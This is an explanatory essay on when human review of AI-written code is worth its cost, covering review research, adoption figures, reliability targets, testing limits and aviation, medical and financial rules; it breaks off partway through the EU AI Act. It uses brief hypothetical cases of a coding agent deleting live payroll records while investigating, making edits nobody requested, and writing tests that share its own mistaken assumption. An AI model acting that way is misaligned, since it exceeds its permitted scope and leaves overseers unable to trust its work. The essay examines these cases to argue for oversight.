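# Human review of AI-written software: how long it is needed and what that depends on

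## Code review and the spread of AI-written code

In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before it is added to the shared code. Michael Fagan at IBM set out a formal procedure for this in 1976, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Most companies now use a lighter process, in which a reviewer opens the edit in a software tool when time allows, comments on particular lines, and approves the edit or asks for corrections. For nearly all of this history, people wrote the code being reviewed. AI systems now write much of the code at some companies, faster than people can read it, and engineers disagree about whether a person still needs to read all of it, or any of it.

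### The path of a change

A hypothetical payroll program underpays people whose night shifts run past midnight, because it splits each shift at midnight and so misses the overtime. A customer's complaint leads to a request to fix the overtime calculation.

Suppose a developer takes the job. She works out an approach, perhaps after asking a colleague, edits the files, and runs the program's tests, which are small programs that check that known inputs give the expected outputs. Then she submits her edits for approval as a *change*, which most programmers call a pull request. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes what happened next at Microsoft. The author of a change chose the reviewers and wrote a short description, and an in-house tool named CodeFlow notified the reviewers by email. They saw the list of edited files with the differences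 highlighted, attached comments to lines, and debated them with the author in threads until they were ready to sign off. After sign-off, the author can *merge* the change, which makes it part of the shared codebase. Some time later the company releases a new version, which may correct the night workers' pay or introduce a different error in it.

The developer can also give the same request to a *coding agent*. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines this as a large language model that runs in a loop until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition, and that can read and write files, run commands and tests, and look things up in documentation. The agent searches for the overtime code, edits it, runs the tests, finds that two of them fail, edits again, and opens a pull request with a description that it has also written. The pull request can then follow the same path as before,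 or another AI system can read the change and comment on it or approve it (*automated review*), and a script can merge it.

A person can look in at five points along the way.

| Point | What there is to look at | A person writes the code | An agent writes the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended approach | The author makes it and may talk it over | The agent may print a plan for approval, or just start |
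| Actions | Files opened, commands run | The author knows what she did; nobody else watches | A person can approve commands one at a time, follow along, or read a log later |
| Code | The edits themselves | A colleague reads them | The requester, a colleague, another AI system or nobody reads them |
| Running result | How the program behaves | The author and testers try it | The same people can try it; the agent also runs tests |
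| Release | The decision to ship, and the live system | Engineers ship it, watch for faults and undo it if need be | The same |

*Human review* here means that a person other than the code's author reads a change and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. It covers only the code row, so it can miss harm caused by an agent's actions. If an agent with access to the live payroll database deletes some records while it investigates the bug, the finished change may show no trace of the deletion.

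The two columns also differ, less obviously, in how many people have understood the code by the time it merges. When a developer writes the fix and a colleague reviews it, two people have understood it, and without review, one person still has. When an agent writes the fix, the reviewer may be the first person to read it, so without review the code may merge without anyone having understood it.

People in the field often describe oversight by where the human stands relative to "the loop". With a *human in the loop*, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene, but the system doesn't wait for approval. Where the human is *absent*, nobody approves or monitors, and the company learns of faults from alarms or customer complaints. These labels are useful only when applied to a specific step, because oversight of a single change can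 vary from step to step. For example, a team might let the agent run commands unobserved (absent), require a person to approve the code (in the loop), and then release it automatically while an engineer watches the error graphs (on the loop). Even when a person's approval is required, that person may not have examined the change closely. Many approvals are *silent approvals*, given without any written comment, and the record alone doesn't show how long the approver spent on the change.

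A *serious defect* is a fault that would cause material harm if it reached users, and an *escaped defect* is one that did reach them, despite every check. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that the writer and the checker of the code share. Suppose the agent writes code on the wrong assumption that overtime rules reset at midnight, then writes a test on the same assumption, and the test passes. A second AI system that makes the same assumption might approve both, and so might a human programmer who has never worked on payroll. The person most likely to object is someone with *domain expertise*, which is knowledge of the field the software serves, as distinct from knowledge of programming or of the codebase.

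### What review is for

Fagan's inspections were mainly for finding defects, and most people would still give that as the reason for code review. Bacchelli and Bird studied what programmers expect from review and what they get. They watched 17 Microsoft employees review real changes and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

The programmers' most important reason was finding defects, which 44% ranked first. The second was code improvement, which 39% ranked first and which covers readability, consistency, the removal of dead code and other matters that don't affect correctness. (The first-place shares for all the reasons add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people ranked several reasons first.) The third was alternative solutions, where the reviewer suggests a better approach. Three social reasons followed. The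 first was knowledge transfer, since author and reviewer learn from each other and newcomers learn the codebase. Next was team awareness, which means that colleagues know what is about to change and nobody can alter the program in secret. The last was shared ownership, so that more than one person can look after each part.

The reviewers' comments did not match this ranking very well. Of the 570 comments, 29% concerned code improvements and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Five comments dealt with security. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that code review may be unreliable for quality assurance.

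I'd be careful with that 14%, though.

The 14% figure is the share of comments that were about defects, and it doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers caught. A reviewer who leaves six comments about variable names and one about a serious bug also scores 14%, even though the bug comment is worth far more than the other six. Comments are an even worse guide to the social goals of review. Only 12 of the 570 comments were specifically about passing on knowledge, but a colleague can learn from reading a change without writing a comment. The study also covers only one company in 2012, where people wrote all the code.

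The list of goals still matters because anyone who proposes to replace the human reader has to explain how each goal will be met. A better bug-finding tool can take over defect detection but leave the team knowing less about its own software. An automatic formatter already handles much of the consistency work. An AI system can write a clear summary of every change, but the team learns about the change only if someone reads the summary. Half of the teaching may disappear when an agent writes the code, because a junior developer who gets a comment about midnight shifts will probably remember it next month, while an agent generally needs somebody to write the lesson into its instructions.

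### How much code AI systems write, and who reads it

In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Pichai added that engineers approve this code, so a person was still involved, at least formally. He did not define the measure, which might include both lines that an engineer accepted from autocomplete suggestions and lines from an agent that worked alone for an hour.

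Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers only lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but volume is the relevant measure for review, since somebody or something has to read those lines. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge.

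Both companies sell AI coding tools and are reporting on themselves, so neither is a good guide to the average software team. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work records from more than 700 companies up to March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, citing Ars Technica, reports that agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (also called pull requests) and 23.3% of review comments in that month. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% on average, and the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%.

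Survey figures differ too. Most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less, according to LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), an April article from a publisher for engineering leaders. Sonar, which sells code-verification tools, reported an average of 65% from its own survey, according to NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds*, but that figure includes all code that AI "generates or significantly assists with". Much of the variation probably comes from what each source counts. For example, a developer who submits an agent-written change under her own name could raise the share of AI-written lines but not the share of agent-submitted changes.

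The most recent figures on who reviews AI-written code come from a second LeadDev survey, reported in November 2026 in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026). LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, the arrangement most exposed to correlated errors.

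In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that all those organisations have stopped involving people. If both questions went to the same people, at least 29% of them work in places that do both. The greater weakness is in how thorough the manual review is. Some 58% said that reviewers understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

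The workload has grown at the same time. Half of the respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, 67% said that pull requests had become larger, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells automated review and so has an interest in that last finding. But the finding is consistent with the Harvard data and Anthropic's account of its own bottleneck, so I doubt that the sponsor's interest fully explains it.

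People also disagree about who is responsible for AI-written code. When LeadDev asked who answers for a change that one agent writes, another agent reviews and an automated system merges, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

### What a human reader is worth

Reading costs time. Monperrus, who argues that agents should replace mandatory human review, cites a study at Google for the estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it, and he adds that authors routinely wait more than a day for useful feedback. Against that cost stands the harm that the reader prevents, which depends on four quantities:

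- the *error rate*, *p*: the probability that a change contains a serious defect before any check;
- the *automated detection rate*, *a*: the share of serious defects that automated checks catch, including tests, scanners and AI reviewers;
- the *human detection rate*, *h*: the share of the remaining serious defects that a human reviewer catches;
- the harm, *D*, that a serious defect does if it escapes.

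Without a human reader the expected harm from a change is *p*(1 − *a*)*D*. With one it is *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)*D*. The reader is worth having when the difference exceeds the cost of the reading, *R*, in working time and delay:

*p* × (1 − *a*) × *h* × *D* > *R*

As an invented example, suppose 2% of changes contain a serious defect (*p*), automated checks catch half of those (*a*), a reviewer catches 30% of the rest, and each escaped defect costs $50,000. Review then saves an average of $150 per change, which justifies an hour of reading at $100. If a better agent lowers *p* to 1% and better checks raise *a* to 80%, the saving drops to $30, which is less than the hour costs. But in a part of the system where an escaped defect costs $5 million, review saves an average of $3,000 per change even with these improvements.

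Better AI systems lower *p* and raise *a*, and both changes weaken the case for human review. The other terms can move in either direction. The defects that survive good automated checks may be subtle ones that people also miss, which would lower *h*. Companies may give more consequential work to agents they have come to trust, which would raise *D*. Larger changes raise *R*, while clearer explanations lower it. The social goals of review affect these terms more slowly. A team that stops reading its code may find a year later that nobody can specify the next change properly or review it well, which raises *p* and lowers *h*.

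The usual measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, does not give a value for *p* either. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Anthropic, drawing on measurements by the research organisation METR, estimates that it doubles roughly every four months. But the headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for a payroll company to merge code without reading it.

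Does human review of a given code change reduce expected harm enough to justify the reviewer's time, and how does the answer shift as AI systems improve?

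## Setting the reliability the software must reach

A defect that reaches users can delay someone by ten seconds or bring down an aircraft, so a team can't tell whether a change deserves an hour of reading until someone has set a number for how often the software may fail. Requiring that it never fail isn't enough, because large programs do fail sometimes and each step towards perfection tends to cost more than the one before. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, puts the cost of an extra increment of reliability at up to 100 times that of the previous one.

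### From harm to a number

Each reliability target has to apply to one particular failure, because the same program can fail in ways that differ enormously in harm. How rare the failure must be depends on how badly it hurts each person, how many people it affects, how long it lasts before anyone notices, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in the payroll program underpays 500 night workers by $60 each a month. If they notice it on the first payslip, they are short by $30,000. If nobody notices for two years, they are short by $720,000, and some of them have left and will never get the money. If the company will accept an average of $3,000 a year in underpaid wages from this kind of fault, it can accept one that is noticed on the first payslip once in 10 years (1 in 120 monthly pay runs), but one that goes unnoticed for two years only once in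 240 years (1 in 2,880 runs). A monthly report that reliably flagged odd changes in pay would therefore let the company accept the fault 24 times as often, with no improvement to the payroll code.

Division like this works less well when the harm can't be reversed. Google compares two failures in an app that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes don't load, which annoys people until engineers fix it. In the other, one user sees another user's private contacts, and no fix can make that person forget them. Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service in the second case while engineers investigate, accepting a large but reversible failure to avoid a little more irreversible harm.

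Aviation has an unusually explicit severity scale. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), matches each class of failure to a frequency per flight hour.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 hours |
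| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours |

From "minor" upwards, each step in severity makes the acceptable frequency 100 times lower. The guidance treats hidden failures separately, since a broken backup does no harm until the main system breaks too. Designers should eliminate significant hidden failures where they can. Where they can't, one accepted approach is to multiply the failure rate by the time a failure can stay hidden, and keep the result below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

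The reliability target also needs a unit that suits how the software is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, suggest failures per hour for a system that controls something continuously, and failures per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For flight controls, they suggest that failures per flight may make more sense than failures per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. For payroll, the natural unit is probably the pay run.

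### A script, a web service and an aircraft

A script's reliability target should depend on what it can affect, however briefly anyone plans to keep the code. Suppose a developer writes a script to count last year's overtime shifts by site for one meeting. She can rerun it if it crashes and check the totals if they look odd, so she might accept a failure in one run out of ten. If the script also deletes duplicate shift records from the live payroll database, it needs a stricter target, because a failure could destroy records that the company needs to pay people.

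For a web service, the usual target is availability, the share of time that the service works or the share of requests that it answers successfully. At 99.9% availability, a service can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, according to Google's *Availability Table*. At 99.99%, it can be down for only 4.3 minutes, which hardly gives an engineer time to respond to the alarm. Google gives 99.9% as a typical target to promise business customers of its workplace apps, with contractual penalties for missing it. It set a lower target for YouTube after buying it in 2006, because developing features quickly mattered more there. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

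Google also uses the target to decide when teams can release new versions. It calls the permitted unreliability an *error budget*, and teams can keep releasing until failures have used it up. A bad release that takes the service down for 30 minutes would use about 70% of a 43-minute budget. This gives a team some room for mistakes that show up as downtime. But a payslip page that loads promptly with the wrong amount counts as a success, so the service needs a separate and probably stricter target for wrong amounts.

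For aircraft, the catastrophic failure of a function must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure over 30 years.

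### How many clean trials it takes

The most direct evidence that software meets its target is a long run without a failure. Let *q* be the probability that the software fails in one trial, where a trial might be a pay run, a web request or an hour of flight. (This is different from *p*, the probability that a change contains a serious defect.) If the trials are independent, the probability that *n* in a row succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

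When *q* is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. So a clean run is evidence against large values of *q*, and the convention is to rule out any value that would have given the run less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is very nearly −*q*, and therefore

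*q* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations, for example, hasn't ruled out a death rate of 3%.

| Target | Clean trials needed | How long that takes |
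|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 runs (the script) | 30 | Longer than anyone will keep the script |
| 1 in 120 pay runs | 360 | 30 years of monthly pay runs |
| 1 in 1,000 web requests | 3,000 | Under two minutes at 2.5 million requests a day |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years on one aircraft that never lands |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that this overstatement grows when several such bounds are combined, so adding the bounds for ten components gives too high a figure for the whole system. The rule also applies only if the trials produce no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials.

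### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 examined whether any cleverer method could avoid the 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA modelled a control program that receives a steady stream of inputs, each with the same small probability of causing a failure. They required a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At ten inputs per second, the program may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

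One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs that testers have already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the model stayed perfectly accurate throughout, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In one command and control system they looked at, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

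The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If three versions each independently fail once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. The human programmers had made correlated errors too. Testing can't rule out such errors at the required level either, because versions that failed together once in 10 million hours would probably get through a century of testing without doing so.

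Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. The program therefore has even odds of lasting as long again, so the observer must have seen a billion hours without a failure to give it even odds of surviving another billion.

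They also considered what other evidence might justify confidence in advance. Even if a development method has produced ultra-reliable software ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought combining all the evidence was better than relying on one kind, but not dramatically better. They concluded that there was no way to validate complex software at the highest levels of reliability before it had run for a very long time.

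Software may reach these levels of reliability, but it is hard to know beforehand that it will. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Confidence therefore has to come partly from a design that keeps the critical part small and simple, separates it from everything else, and adds independent safeguards so that no single program has to be almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and separate safety mechanisms had to make up the difference. For complex aircraft systems, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as part of the evidence, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe.

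Human review of the code is one of these other sources of confidence, but nobody can run reviewed code for 3 billion hours either. At one failure in a billion hours, the case for review rests on judgement about which faults people can see in the code, and a person's approval is no substitute for the missing test evidence.

The level of reliability at which these limits start to apply is open to dispute. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that merely following a standard in such a case may miss opportunities to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. They had meant that the limit depends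 on the system and on the evidence available for it.

Payroll software shows how much testing time depends on the system. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to even their extreme target would take only 16 days. They set the exception aside because such programs aren't usually real-time systems, but much business software fits it. A company that could replay a month's pay in one minute would get through its 360 pay runs in six hours.

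It would need 360 realistic sets of shift records, though, and the correct pay for each. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the answers are judged correctly. If a coding agent writes both the program and the expected answers, both could contain the same error, and all 360 runs could pass despite it.

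### Software that changes every day

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, realistic inputs and software that stays the same. All of these assumptions can fail.

The assumption that trials are independent fits web requests badly, because an outage makes many requests fail together. A service may answer 3,000 requests correctly in two minutes on Tuesday and answer none for an hour on Friday. The Tuesday requests share a network, a database and a level of traffic, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. This is a reason to judge availability over months.

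Realistic test inputs are hard to arrange. A thousand test shifts that all end before midnight provide no evidence about the overtime bug. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A year without failures at a company with no night shift is therefore very weak evidence that the software will be reliable in a hospital.

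AI-written code is most likely to violate the assumption that the software stays the same. Strictly, *n* counts trials of one version, so any change restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to regain high confidence was to run the fixed program for a long time without trouble. Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 hours. Showing that takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days on one machine. If the team releases a new version every day, no version runs for more than 24 hours on that machine, and the bound on the failure rate never falls below one failure in eight hours.

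A team can collect hours of use faster by running the software on more machines. With 125 servers, it can collect 3,000 hours in a day, as long as the servers handle a varied and realistic load. The team behind a busy web service may therefore be able to show after every release that the software still meets a modest target. Live use can't provide enough hours to do this for a payroll program that runs once a month, or for an aircraft function even if its code never changed. Frequent changes by agents make the task harder because each version spends less time in use before the next release.

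Discarding all the old evidence after every edit would be too strict, because most of the program is unchanged. Engineers build trust through small improvements to a proven design. Littlewood and Strigini accept this where the interactions among the parts are simple and well understood, but they also report that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. To carry old evidence over, someone has to establish what the change can't affect. Changing the font on a payslip, for example, should not affect the overtime calculation, so the calculation's clean record would still count. But if an agent also tidied up the date-handling code while changing the font, that record may no longer apply. A human reviewer or an automated tool might notice the extra change, but only if one of them checks for it.

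### The failure rate and the share of bad changes

The targets above concern how often the running software fails. People who argue about AI-written code often quote a different measure, the share of changes that contain defects. The two are related, but knowing one is not enough to calculate the other.

Faults differ hugely in how often they cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A program with 100 such faults would fail about once in 50 years, while a program with a single fault that mishandles every shift past midnight would fail every night. The number of machines running the software also matters. If a million machines ran a program all day, just one of those 5,000-year faults would cause about 200 failures a year.

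To convert the share of bad changes into a failure rate, a team also needs to know how many changes it makes, how often each defect causes a failure, and how long the defect stays in place. In an example that again uses invented figures, a web service is allowed 43 minutes of downtime a month, and each bad change causes 20 minutes of downtime before engineers reverse it. The team can make two bad changes a month and stay within that limit. If it merges 100 changes a month, up to 2% of them can be bad. If agents raise that to 800 changes and nothing else improves, only 0.25% can be bad, so agents that make as many mistakes per change as the people they replaced would miss the target.

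A month without downtime also doesn't show that the month's changes were sound, because their defects may appear only on rare inputs or may produce wrong amounts that no alarm detects. If the team instead inspected 3,000 changes thoroughly and found no serious defect, the 3/*n* rule would put *p* below about 1 in 1,000. That would still put no limit on how often the software fails, since the next bad change could break every request.

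## Checking whether a rule requires a person to approve the code

For some software, a regulator's rules, a law or the project's own policy sets who must check a change. The team then weighs the harm a reviewer would prevent against the reviewer's time only to decide whether to do more than the rule requires. An aircraft maker that has committed to having someone other than the developer check its code can't drop that check just because a new agent makes half as many mistakes.

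People often describe a rule as requiring human review when it requires something else. Rules on software make three different demands:

- *reading*: a person looks at the code itself;
- *independent verification*: someone other than the developer checks that the code does what it should, which may or may not involve reading it;
- *liability*: a person or a company answers for the harm if the code fails.

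A rule can require a company to have someone read the code, have someone independent verify the program, or take responsibility for its results. A company can meet any one of these requirements without the others. If a payroll developer reads her agent's code closely and merges it herself, nobody independent has verified it. A test team can verify the program without reading the source code. The employer owes night workers their overtime even if nobody read or tested the code.

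### Aircraft software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. It isn't law, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the regulations. A company that uses it for this purpose should meet every objective for its software's level. European guidance matches the FAA's as far as practicable.

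Safety engineers work out the worst effect that a software failure could have, and that effect determines the software's level under DO-178C. Level A covers catastrophic failures, which must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
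| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Under the standard, verification has *independence* if someone other than the item's developer checks the item, or if a tool does the equivalent of that human check. So even Level A doesn't strictly require a human reader, although people do much of this work because suitable tools don't exist.

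Several objectives apply directly to the source code, which must match the detailed requirements and the design, follow the coding standard, and be accurate. Checking accuracy includes checking for arithmetic overflow and worst-case running time. Each part of the code must also trace back to a requirement. If an agent tidies up the date-handling code while changing a font, this check should catch the extra edit, since no requirement calls for it.

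At Level A, someone independent must check that the code is accurate and matches the requirements and the design. At Level B, only the check against the requirements must be independent. At Level C, the author may do all of the source code checks. At Level D, none of these checks apply, so a company can meet the standard without anyone reading the code, though it must still test the program against its higher-level requirements.

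### When a tool can replace the check

Under DO-178C, a tool needs *qualification* if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, describes the same rule. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be trusted for that use. A companion document, DO-330, lists the evidence needed. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually aren't qualified because engineers test the resulting program anyway.

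DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For Level A software, they would apply to a general-purpose language model as follows.

| What the model does | What the company still does | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts code | All the usual reviews and tests | None |
| Writes code | Skips some of the checks on that code | TQL-1 |
| Reviews code in place of a person | All the other checks | TQL-5 |
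| Reviews code in place of a person | Drops some other check as well, relying on the model's review | TQL-4 |

An aircraft company can therefore use a language model to draft Level A code today, but doing so saves only the writing time. The company also has to decide who counts as the developer. If an engineer asks a model for a braking function, reads the result and corrects two lines, she could be seen as either the developer or the independent checker. DO-178C predates such tools and doesn't settle the question. The safer reading is that she is the developer and a second person must do the independent checks. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety supports this reading, since one of its principles is to treat AI as a tool rather than a human and assign responsibility clearly.

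For now, developers cannot skip the checks on the model's code. TQL-1 requires much the same evidence about the tool as Level A requires about flight software, including requirements, design, reviewed code and thorough tests. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no engineer can trace to requirements.

The requirements for using a model as the reviewer look lighter, because TQL-5 mostly requires the company to define what the tool must do in its project and show that it does it. That is manageable for a scanner that flags one forbidden instruction, but much harder for a model that is supposed to notice any mismatch between code and requirement. By the 3/*n* rule, the model would have to catch about 3,000 realistic planted faults without a single miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. When a previously qualified verification tool changes, the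 FAA circular calls for an analysis of the change and renewed verification or qualification. A company would therefore want to keep using the same model version, which a hosted service may not allow.

### What the regulators have said about AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied the same logic to AI tools in a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but an organisation that relies on unverified output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk (EASA, 2026). The paper describes EASA's approach and isn't binding.

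Most of EASA's other recent work concerns AI that operates in aviation, such as a system that assists a pilot. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA (2026) then released a draft of its third concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where the human may be remote or absent. EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September event.

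The difference between AI that writes an aircraft's software and AI that runs on the aircraft matters a great deal here. When a language model writes ordinary flight-control code, engineers can read it, trace it to requirements and test it like any other code. A neural network that steers the aircraft has no readable source code that explains its decisions. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) addressed this harder case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy. They built a safety argument for a hypothetical network that helps an aircraft line up with the runway's centre after touchdown. The argument is organised around whether the system has the right intent, implements it correctly and does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering this approach as an alternative for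 software that existing standards don't fit.

The FAA has been less specific than EASA about AI tools. According to JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), an article by an aviation consultancy, no FAA rule or circular covers AI-based aircraft design, and AI output has to meet the existing requirements like any other design data. More specific standards are in development, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides list an aviation AI standard planned for the end of 2026 and a draft international standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

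### Medical devices and finance

Medical device makers generally follow IEC 62304, a 2006 standard amended in 2015. It sorts software into Class A, where a failure can't lead to unacceptable risk, Class B, where it could cause a minor injury, and Class C, where it could cause death or serious injury. (In aviation, A is the most severe level.) For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must verify each unit of the software against acceptance criteria, and Class C adds criteria covering issues such as memory overflows and fault handling. The manufacturer can choose code review, automated analysis or testing as the method, so the standard doesn't require a person to read the code.

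The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recommended independent review in its 2002 guidance on software validation, especially for higher risks. Its regulation also used to require that each formal design review include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. On 2 February 2026, a new regulation replaced that one. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires reviews to include representatives of the functions involved and other specialists but doesn't explicitly require an independent reviewer. A company whose own procedures still require one has to follow them or change them.

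Finance has stronger rules about who approves a change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its detailed rules require whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever requests and implements it. They also require source code reviews, but describe these as static testing (analysing the code without running it) and dynamic testing (analysing it while it runs). A bank would struggle to show independence if one AI agent wrote a change and a second agent from the same team approved it.

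PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, binds companies by contract. It requires them to review custom software for security weaknesses before release, but the review may be automated. The explicit requirements for people apply only if a company chooses to review by hand, in which case the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change.

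Some financial regulators require human oversight of AI itself. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when AI is used for strategic functions such as approving credit or opening accounts. Kang argues that when agents write the code for these functions, the question of oversight extends to how the code is developed. This goes further than the policy as he describes it, because a credit program can approve loans using fixed rules that an agent wrote, without using any AI itself. His claim that the bank remains responsible for the code in either case is firmer.

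### European Union law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the rule people are most likely to mistake for a code review requirement. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design the systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid over-trusting it, override its output and stop it.

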